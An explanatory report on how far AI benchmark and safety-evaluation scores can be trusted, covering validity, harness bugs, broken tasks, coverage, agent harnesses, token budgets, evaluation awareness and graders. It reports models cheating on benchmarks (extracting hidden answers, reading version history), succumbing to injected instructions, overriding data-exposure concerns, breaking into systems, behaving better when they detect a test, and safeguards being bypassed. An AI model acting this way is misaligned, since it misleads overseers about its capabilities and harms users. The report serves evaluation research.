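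These counts describe what authors wrote in their papers, and a paper's discussion of validity, or lack of one, does not establish whether its benchmark is valid. The reviewers also had to use judgement. For the 46 papers that two of them read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It is good evidence that common practice is weak, but much weaker evidence about any one benchmark.

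Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. They should admit the limits of reused data and guard against contamination, where test questions or answers leak into a model's training data. They should also use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and explain why the benchmark supports the claims they base on it. On the choice of tasks, Bean and colleagues add that a small, well-designed dataset can have higher construct validity than a large one.

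Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its developers defined their subject clearly, wrote new questions and reported results over several runs, but they did not analyse the models' errors or keep a secret set of questions. Models have since scored markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less sure about treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

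So the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) base a method on this point in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers to the framework from their paper "Measurement to Meaning". They advise readers to start by asking whether a claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. Readers should then state the claim exactly, and only then look at the evidence.

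Five questions help with that last step. Does the test cover all the relevant cases (content validity)? Do its results agree with an established standard (criterion validity)? Does it measure only the intended quality (construct validity)? Do the results carry over to other settings (external validity)? What happens when people interpret and act on the score (consequential validity)?

Salaudeen and colleagues apply these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions at this level in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer would need more evidence to claim the same for medicine or engineering, or for open-ended questions, and GPQA offers hardly any support for a claim about reasoning in general. Another 448 questions of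 the same type would strengthen the first claim but add almost no support for the claim about general reasoning.

### A "safety score" that measures refusals

Suppose a developer sends a model 500 harmful requests that all name the harm openly, such as "Explain how to commit identity theft." The model refuses 495 of them, and the developer announces that the model is "99% safe".

The score is good evidence that the model refuses blunt requests like these. It is weaker evidence that it refuses people who intend harm, since few of them write so bluntly. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench contain an unrealistic number of words that give away the intent. The score is weaker evidence still that the model is safe, because many harms involve no request the model should refuse. For example, a parent may ask about a child's medicine and get the wrong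 dose.

A program that refuses every request, even one for a soup recipe, would also score 100%. The developer could rule this out by adding a second set of harmless requests that the model should answer, but adding another 5,000 harmful requests would not rule it out.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, measured how much the setting of a request can change a model's safety score. They gave 18 models items from 19 public safety benchmarks, first as published and then with the same requests placed inside realistic scenarios that included instructions to the model, background documents and an earlier conversation. Qwen 3.7 Flash's safety score fell from 81.2 out of 100 on the published items to 64.3 in the scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 79.9 to 88.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72.1 to 51.5, and Claude Sonnet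 5's rose from 85.8 to 90.7.

A buyer therefore can't correct a score from plain requests by subtracting a few points, because the size and direction of the change vary between models. Some of the change may come from rewriting the items as scenarios. A person who compared 32 of the scenarios with the original items thought four no longer tested the same harm. That could explain a shift of a few points, but hardly a 24-point gap between two models that had scored almost the same.

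### Faults in the scoring software

A mistake in the harness can make a sound benchmark produce a wrong score. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey of 57 harnesses was the source for the earlier account of a test run, also collected 19,638 reports that users had filed about those harnesses on GitHub. They kept the 16,560 that affected how an evaluation ran and sorted them by cause. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and a language model sorted the rest once its labels closely matched theirs.

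The most common causes of the reports were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%), and missing checks on inputs or outputs (17.2%). Scoring errors, in which the code runs normally but calculates the wrong result, made up 8.3%, or roughly 1,370 reports. Among reports about the assessment stage, though, scoring errors were the most common cause, at 25.9%.

The true share of scoring errors may well be higher, because users who need a missing feature notice at once, but have no reason to complain about a wrong score that looks plausible. The counts also don't distinguish trivial errors from disastrous ones.

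Zhao and colleagues describe several errors that users caught. One harness was meant to measure how closely the region a model marked in an image overlapped the true region. Its formula left out any area marked by mistake, so a model could mark far too much without lowering its score. Another harness relied on the "unknown" answers in a test of social bias always being at the same positions in a list. When somebody ran it on data with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers. The same harness gave Llama-3.1-8B almost perfect scores for summarising long documents, an error that a user discovered only by comparing the scores with published results.

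Those last marks were absurdly high, but many faults are much harder to see. In ordinary software a test passes or fails, so a fault often makes a passing test fail. A benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of items, so a fault that affects a few of them changes it only slightly.

Suppose the retailer's grading code mistakenly looks for the first "approve" or "refuse" in each reply instead of the last. In eight of the 400 replies, the assistant mentions the customer's request to approve a refund and then correctly refuses it. The code marks all eight as failures, and the score drops from 97% to 95%. The code doesn't crash, and a different sample of 400 messages could easily have produced the same drop by chance. If the code also passed eight replies that wrongly refused a refund, the score would return to 97%, even though 16 replies had been marked wrongly. Running 40,000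 messages through the same code would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct the grading error.

Only 22.8% of harnesses can attach an uncertainty estimate to a score, and only 8.8% can raise an alert when a score falls between runs. Without an uncertainty estimate, a user cannot tell whether a two-point drop is worth investigating. Even an alert would catch only faults introduced after the first run, because a fault present from the start causes no drop.

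Zhao and colleagues recommend testing the scoring code like any other software. Developers can check rules that must always hold, such as "a perfect answer never lowers a score", or run two independently written scorers on the same replies and examine every case where the results differ. For the retailer, a dozen replies containing both "approve" and "refuse" would have exposed the fault in a few minutes.

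### Reading the runs behind a score

Scoring code can also work as intended and still pass a model that did not do the task. METR has to deal with this when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model should complete half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length.

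For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut. When METR excluded these successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR reviews its test runs. METR runs each task six times, which gives about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several people examine these and decide whether to change the scores. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

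A correction can halve the estimate partly because few tasks are very long. In an update to its method, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Disallowing a few passes among those 31 can move the 50% point a long way. In the same update, METR changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, the subject of a June report by METR (2026). METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards the cheating runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes,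 the estimate is more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The lowest figure is therefore not necessarily the cautious one for someone worried about what the model can do. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend when it concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. Another thousand runs on the same tasks would presumably have included more cheating, and METR would still have had to choose between the three figures.

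### Broken tasks

Audits of coding benchmarks have found that many tasks were faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model sees a description of a problem and writes a fix, and the harness runs the project's own tests on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% had serious faults. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

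OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI also found contamination. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

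Later the same year, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers also reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks this closer review, so the audit could have missed faults in them.

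The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests reject correct work because they require details that are missing from the instructions. This fault matters most to a regulator who takes a low score as proof that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete work, which is a concern for a company that takes a high score as proof that a model can do a job. The engineers saw insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure of 4.1%.

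The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The models almost certainly improved, but the score is a poor measure of how much. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, yet a rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 75 passes must be on broken tasks. Broken tasks can still account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points come from sound tasks.

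That conclusion assumes that the models earned their passes on the sound tasks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked this in 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. One language model read each run and judged whether the agent had done the work, and another challenged the verdict. The researchers recorded a violation only if evidence showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating had affected the grade or was meant to.

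The most common opportunity on SWE-Bench Pro was the project's version history. The tasks come from changes that human programmers have already made, and some copies of the projects still contained those changes, so an agent could look up the answer. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did something of this kind at least once on 24% of 49 tasks, and its later model Fable 5 did so on 73% of the same tasks. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

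These percentages may not reflect the models alone, because the runs differed in how easily an agent could reach the internet or the version history. The method was also checked on only 39 runs, which two of the researchers labelled independently. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31, but those were probably the easier runs to judge.

The drop for the newest models seems real. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task is then left out of a comparison of passes. Luo and colleagues allowed for this by looking only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had passed. Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of them and Fable 5.1 on 11%.

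In other audits, researchers tell agents to cheat and count how often they succeed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found that agents could pass 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks without doing them. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), nine out of ten agent benchmarks were open to cheating on almost every task. These figures measure how many tasks agents can cheat on. In ordinary runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on only about 1% to 13% of the tasks they compared, depending on the model.

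Repairs can also be incomplete. Luo and colleagues once blocked the route an agent had used to reach an answer, then found that the same information was still available by another route. They now rerun the old exploit after each repair, let agents make fresh attempts, and check those attempts for new exploits. A more capable model may find a shortcut that earlier models missed, so an audit of past runs offers only limited reassurance about new ones.

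### How to judge coverage

Even a benchmark without these faults covers only the situations its authors thought to include. To judge coverage, an evaluator can list the relevant risks, the contexts in which people will use the system, and the configurations in which it will run. The evaluator can then combine each risk with each context and configuration, and coverage is the share of these combinations that the tests include.

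The retailer might list six risks, including refusing a legally required refund and revealing another customer's address. It might list five contexts, such as a short message in English, a message in another language, and a long argument with an angry customer. It could have four configurations: the normal assistant, the assistant with the order database offline, a cheaper backup model for busy periods, and the next version of the main model. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 cells.

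Suppose the engineers have 50,000 prompts that test three of the risks in two contexts and two configurations. These prompts cover 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, or 10% of the grid. If the engineers write another 50,000 prompts for the same cells, coverage is still 10%. The table compares this with spreading the original 50,000 over the whole grid. The last column uses the rule of three and assumes no failures and independent prompts. Similar prompts would reduce the effective sample size.

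| Test plan | Coverage | Prompts per tested cell | Upper limit on the failure rate in each tested cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts in 12 cells | 10% | about 4,170 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 prompts in 12 cells | 10% | about 8,330 | 0.04% |
| 50,000 prompts in 120 cells | 100% | about 420 | 0.7% |

Doubling the prompts halves the limit in 12 cells but provides no information about the other 108. Spreading them across all 120 cells gives a limit ten times as high in each cell, but the retailer has some evidence about every cell. The third plan is probably the better use of 50,000 prompts unless the retailer needs to rule out very rare failures in those 12 cells.

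Filling every cell may be too much work when each configuration needs its own set-up. The engineers could instead choose 30 cells that include every pairing of risk and context, risk and configuration, and context and configuration at least once. This covers only 25% of the grid, but it would expose a problem that depends on any two of the three factors. It could miss a problem that needs all three, such as an assistant that reveals an address only when an angry customer argues with the backup model.

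Counting cells equally is seldom right, because some matter far more than others. Suppose the 12 tested cells account for 80% of real conversations, so that coverage weighted by use is 80%. Suppose also that failures are equally likely everywhere but do ten times as much harm, on average, in the untested cells. The tested cells then account for 0.8 units of expected harm and the others for 0.2 × 10 = 2, so coverage weighted by harm is 0.8/2.8, or about 29%. The retailer could truthfully report 10%, 29% or 80% for the same tests. It should settle the weights before anybody has seen the results, and report them with the percentage.

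The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides its lists. If it replaces "another language" with ten named languages, the grid grows to 336 cells and the same 12 cells make up under 4% of it. Coverage figures are useful for comparing two test plans on the same grid, but they mean little for comparing companies that have each drawn up their own.

A team that fills all 120 cells of its grid has covered only the risks it listed. If a seventh risk turns up, the grid should have had 140 cells. To look for missing risks, the team can have outsiders test the assistant without seeing the list, then count how many of the problems they find fit none of its rows. If three of their first ten findings don't fit, the list needs more work before anyone calculates a coverage percentage from it.

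Programmers have long used a similar measure, code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary software with low test coverage tends to have more defects. High coverage is less informative, because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. Researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks as "neuron coverage", the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. This measure has the same weakness, since a neuron can be active while the answer is wrong. A cell in the retailer's grid can likewise be full of prompts that the grader marks incorrectly.

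### Mapping benchmarks to European risk categories

The European code of practice lists risks that researchers can compare with existing benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks under the code's headings. The headings cover 13 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and nine tendencies, such as inventing facts.

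On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to invent facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, so two of the 22 headings accounted for almost 93% of the questions. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The collection is less broad than its size suggests, because MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supply 89% of the questions. If each question counted once, the language model must also have put many of BBQ's questions under a heading other than "discriminatory bias". BBQ is one of the six benchmarks, so if all its questions had gone under "discriminatory bias", that heading alone would have averaged about 17%. But all the headings except invented facts and unreliability together average only about 7%.

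The zeros depend on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. They looked for tests that five large developers mention in their public documents, then left out those for coding and mathematics because they had little direct bearing on safety. The SecureBio tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, were also not among the final six. The result is strong evidence that popular general-purpose benchmarks cannot support a claim about loss of control, however many questions they contain, but it does not show that developers have no tests for loss of control.

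Emmerson and colleagues show that such tests exist. For their Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, they chose 19 benchmarks to represent the code's four main categories of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their 1,188 items are well under 1% of the earlier study's 194,955 questions, yet they cover a subject that none of those questions covered. They admit that coverage is still uneven. Two language models graded 12,039 of the replies, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control, although some other items had fixed answers and did not need this grading.

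The index also tests each model in more than one context, using every item in four altered forms and in a realistic scenario. Users can see either the average of these results or a worst-case score, which takes the lowest result for each item. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50, respectively.

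Part of that drop is automatic, since the lowest of five results can never be above their average. If a model independently gave a safe reply 90% of the time to every form of the request, its average would be 90 but its worst-case score would be 0.9⁵, or about 59. The gap between Llama and Gemma is more informative, because both models faced the same number of attempts and had almost the same average.

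Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the index and then rate how well they understood it. Twenty rated their understanding of what the scores mean as high, but only ten did so for what the scores do not represent.

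## Experiments that change the test set-up and keep the model

A score depends on the model, the agent harness, the budget and the instructions, and a single run cannot show how much each one matters. Researchers can measure the effect of the set-up by keeping the model fixed, changing part of the set-up and running the same tasks again. If the score hardly changes, it is reasonable to treat it as a fact about the model, but if it changes a lot, it describes one configuration and is weak evidence about any other.

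The retailer could do this in an afternoon. Suppose the assistant's instructions include the line "settle every request without involving staff", and the engineers delete it and run the 400 messages again. If wrong decisions fall from twelve to three with the same model, the original 97% was partly a result of that line.

### The same model in different agent harnesses

In *HarnessRisk*, published in August 2026, Bai, Duan and colleagues gave agents 128 ordinary jobs in a simulated environment, such as setting up a connection or dealing with messages. In each job the agent came across material containing a hostile instruction, and the attack succeeded if the agent did the harm the instruction called for. The researchers tested four models in three agent harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot) and two more models in OpenClaw only. Each combination of model and harness had 384 runs, three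 per job. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

GLM-5.2 failed on safety more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It finished the user's job about equally often in both (95.3% and 92.9%), so doing less work does not explain its lower failure rate in Nanobot. The safety ranking also changed, so a buyer would choose GLM-5.2 after testing only in Nanobot but MiniMax M3 after testing in either of the other two set-ups.

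Chance can't plausibly explain GLM-5.2's 42-point gap, which is about eight times its standard error even if the three runs of each job count as one. Grading errors are a more serious worry, because a language model judged the runs. In a sample of 360 runs, its judgments agreed with fixed checks of the agent's actions 89.7% of the time. If it was wrong 10.3% of the time in both harnesses, and every mistake widened the gap, about half of the gap would remain.

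*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding agents on 212 programming tasks that each contain a risk. It used programs instead of a grading model to check whether harm had occurred, for example whether a fake password had reached a server where it did not belong. An agent can also avoid harm because it is unable to do the work, so each task has a harmless twin that requires similar work. A task counts towards the harm rate only if the agent passed the twin in all four attempts, and it counts as harmful if the agent did harm in any of four runs of the risky task. The study tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five agent harnesses, for a total of 86,496 runs.

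GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of the tasks that counted when it ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and on 77.0% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It passed 96.2% of the twins in both harnesses, so a competence test would not have shown the difference.

The harness mattered much less for the other ten models than for GLM-5.3. For each of them, the best and worst harnesses were only 6 to 15 points apart, while the models ranged from 19.8% to 97.7% within Mini-SWE-agent alone. A buyer would usually have gained more by changing the model than by changing the harness. But nobody who tested GLM-5.3 in only one harness could have known that it was the exception. The order of models with similar results could also change with the harness. Qwen3.8-Max did less harm than Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent (19.8% against 28.7%) but more in Claude Code (33.3% against 20.9%).

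Neither study shows which part of a harness is responsible, since changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and memory together. Feng and colleagues suspect the instructions, because those in Codex, unlike those in Mini-SWE-agent, tell the agent to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 noted that a change the user wanted would expose customers' data, considered pausing, and went ahead because its instructions told it to work autonomously. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. Kimi-K3's harm rate was only four points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Codex and Claude Code ran with their approval checks switched off, and their stricter settings might give quite different results.

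The harness affects what a model can do as well as what harm it does. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a controlled comparison in which one package of harness changes raised the number of programming problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. It also cites another benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another. That benchmark has 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first case and six in the second.

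OpenAI has reported a much larger effect. After its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), this tendency can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs in the production ChatGPT harness with its system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation.

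OpenAI published the ratio without the two rates or the number of runs. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave far more risk than a fall from 1% to 0.01%. Gertler and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and warn against treating the figure as a general safety multiplier. Even an exact figure would apply only where the production protections are in place, so it would reassure ChatGPT's customers but would not show that internal tests without those protections are safe.

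### Larger budgets

A test's budget is the amount of work it lets the model do. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber evaluations on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Raising the budget in these evaluations from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. On a range with 32 steps, AISI averaged five or ten runs per model at 100 million tokens, so the estimates for individual models are fairly rough.

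If the successes are genuine, a score on a rising curve is a lower bound on the model's capability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the run may have ended before the model finished. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for that agent harness, since better tools or memory might raise the curve again.

A small token budget also limits agents more on long tasks than on short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. The 32-step range would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models in the study, released as late as April 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million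 tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tested only at the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' capabilities and their rate of improvement.

The token budget matters much less in some fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks, ten times per task, with far more tokens than most published tests allow. The extra budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about the same on FrontierMath, although they used only 12 of its mathematics problems. It added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, probably because the usual budget there is already large. It also added only 0.3 points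 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, even though the usual budget there is small.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies lower budgets to completed runs and finds that the benefit of spending more also varies within security work. Success on the hacking challenges in Cybench rises with spending, but on a test of defensive work the most expensive runs do not necessarily do best.

The value of a larger budget also depends on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. This feedback is realistic for a cyberattack, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked. A doctor asking about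 a rare disease can't tell the model which of its suggestions is right, so the higher figure would be misleading for that use.

Evaluators still have to cap the budget. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that the average cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest average cost per success is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who cannot afford the largest one. Cost also helps evaluators interpret a low success rate. An attack that works one time in 20, at $50 an attempt, costs about $1,000 per success, which many criminals could afford.

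### Models that recognise a test

Being tested can become part of the configuration if the model recognizes the test. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways. The simplest is to count remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls this unprompted awareness. It measures prompted awareness separately, for example by showing the model a finished transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation. A model may answer such questions well but never mention being tested unless asked.

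Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for such remarks while testing GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It gave the model a reason to score below 50%, since a high score might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, so its behaviour showed no sign of sandbagging. But according to OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, 52% of the samples in this condition contained moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in the comparison condition, which had no incentive to fail.

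The incentive apparently revealed that this was a test. A model that recognises a test would answer correctly whether it never sandbags or sandbags only when it thinks nobody is checking. The samples in which GPT-5.5 recognised the test therefore do little to distinguish these two kinds of model, and their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The other 48% are more informative, provided that GPT-5.5 had not recognised the test without saying so.

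Models seem to recognize some tests without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic found stated awareness of being tested at a rate of 0.8% and unstated awareness, inferred from the model's internal activity, at 6.5%.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of measurement in six open models. They built a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, which separated benchmark questions from real conversations better than chance in every model. They then collected 3,000 replies from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark. A grading model found no stated awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a question hardly predicted whether the reply would mention a test, with a correlation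 below 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised the test. The probe may not be reliable either, because it could be responding to the style of benchmark questions.

### Changing what the model believes about the test

Some researchers have directly altered a model's awareness of being tested, because measuring that awareness does not show whether it affects behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and measured covert actions, in which a model hides or misrepresents something that matters to its users or developers. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The effect in both directions is good evidence that o3 behaved better when it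 thought it was being tested, so an ordinary test would probably have understated how often it acted covertly in use.

Such results can mislead, because a model's refusals and its stated awareness of being tested can fall together without one causing the other. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. A broad change to the model's internal activity cut stated awareness from 14.0% to 11.0% and refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%. A narrower change, aimed at individual neurons linked to awareness, reduced awareness far more at a comparable refusal rate. If awareness were the main cause of the refusals, they should have fallen further too. The broad change probably weakened refusals in some other way.

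Changing a model's instructions may reduce evaluation awareness more than changing its internals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a visible marker of awareness it would otherwise leave unstated. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, a larger effect than any internal change had. Telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed system can still be evaluated. Ordinary models may respond differently, since this one was built for the purpose.

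Recognising a test is not in itself a sign of bad intent. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers strengthened internal features of the open model GPT-OSS-20b. Strengthening features linked to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, raised the model's test awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Test awareness also does not always make a model look safer. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that thinks it is taking a performance test may put finishing the task ahead of safety.

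Still, a good result can be worrying if the model may be concealing its behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' raw reasoning and internal activity. It would benefit from that access as an outside evaluator itself, but its experiment on o3 did require the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

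### Which set-up supports which claim

Standard set-ups are still right for comparing models. If an evaluator gives one model better tools or more tokens than another, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models. Rankings can also be more stable than scores. In *Infrathon* (2026), six models worked on long engineering tasks, and their ranking stayed the same from halfway through the time budget, although their scores kept changing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, since a single small budget can hide the newer models' gains.

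OpenAI sets out three kinds of claim and a suitable set-up for each. The last column of the table adds the questions that a good result would not answer.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Whether the model could do more, especially if scores were still rising |
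| Safeguard: the protections stop a certain misuse | The protections in a stated configuration, against the strongest credible attacker with a stated budget | Whether they would stop an attacker with more resources, or still work after an update |
| Comparison: one model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or several chosen in advance | How well either model would do at its best, or in a different harness |

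The changes in ranking that Bai and colleagues found would have shown up with several harnesses but not with a single shared one. OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test a model's tendency to misbehave, partly because a harness that supports longer tasks may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear.

The retailer's claim is narrower than any of these because it concerns one assistant on one website. The right set-up for testing it is therefore the assistant's own. A laboratory's report that the same model can break into a simulated network when given 100 million tokens is hardly relevant to how the assistant handles refunds.

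Disclosing the harness solves part of the problem. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of the agent harness with eight components, including the tools, the memory, the permissions and the checks on outputs. The record would also include the model version and a log of changes during a run, because some agents can now edit their own tools and settings. A company that uses OpenClaw could then see that a reassuring result came from a test in Nanobot. The company still wouldn't know how the model behaves in OpenClaw, and no record of the harness could show whether the model had silently recognised the test.

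The safeguards on GPT-5.5 show that disclosing a gap in testing does not fill it. After six hours of expert work, AISI found an attack that bypassed the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify the final one. OpenAI disclosed this and reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber attacks from its other outside testing campaigns. AISI would have to test that configuration to find out whether its own attack still works.

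## Automated graders and confidence scores

When Bai and colleagues compared agent harnesses, their grading model made too few errors to account for a 42-point gap. But if a harm occurs only once in a thousand conversations, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

### How a grader works

A language-model grader receives a transcript and a rubric (written criteria for a good reply), and returns a verdict that the evaluation harness can count. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes the prompts used in the study. In the simplest prompt, the grader gets one conversation and one criterion, assesses only the last reply, and returns "true" or "false". If the criterion has several parts, the reply must meet all of them to get "true". The retailer's criterion might be "the reply does not promise a refund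 that the policy excludes".

Other graders give a mark on a scale or pick the better of two replies. Simple verdicts are easier to check. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, agreement between graders and people rose by about 20 percentage points when the researchers removed partial credit.

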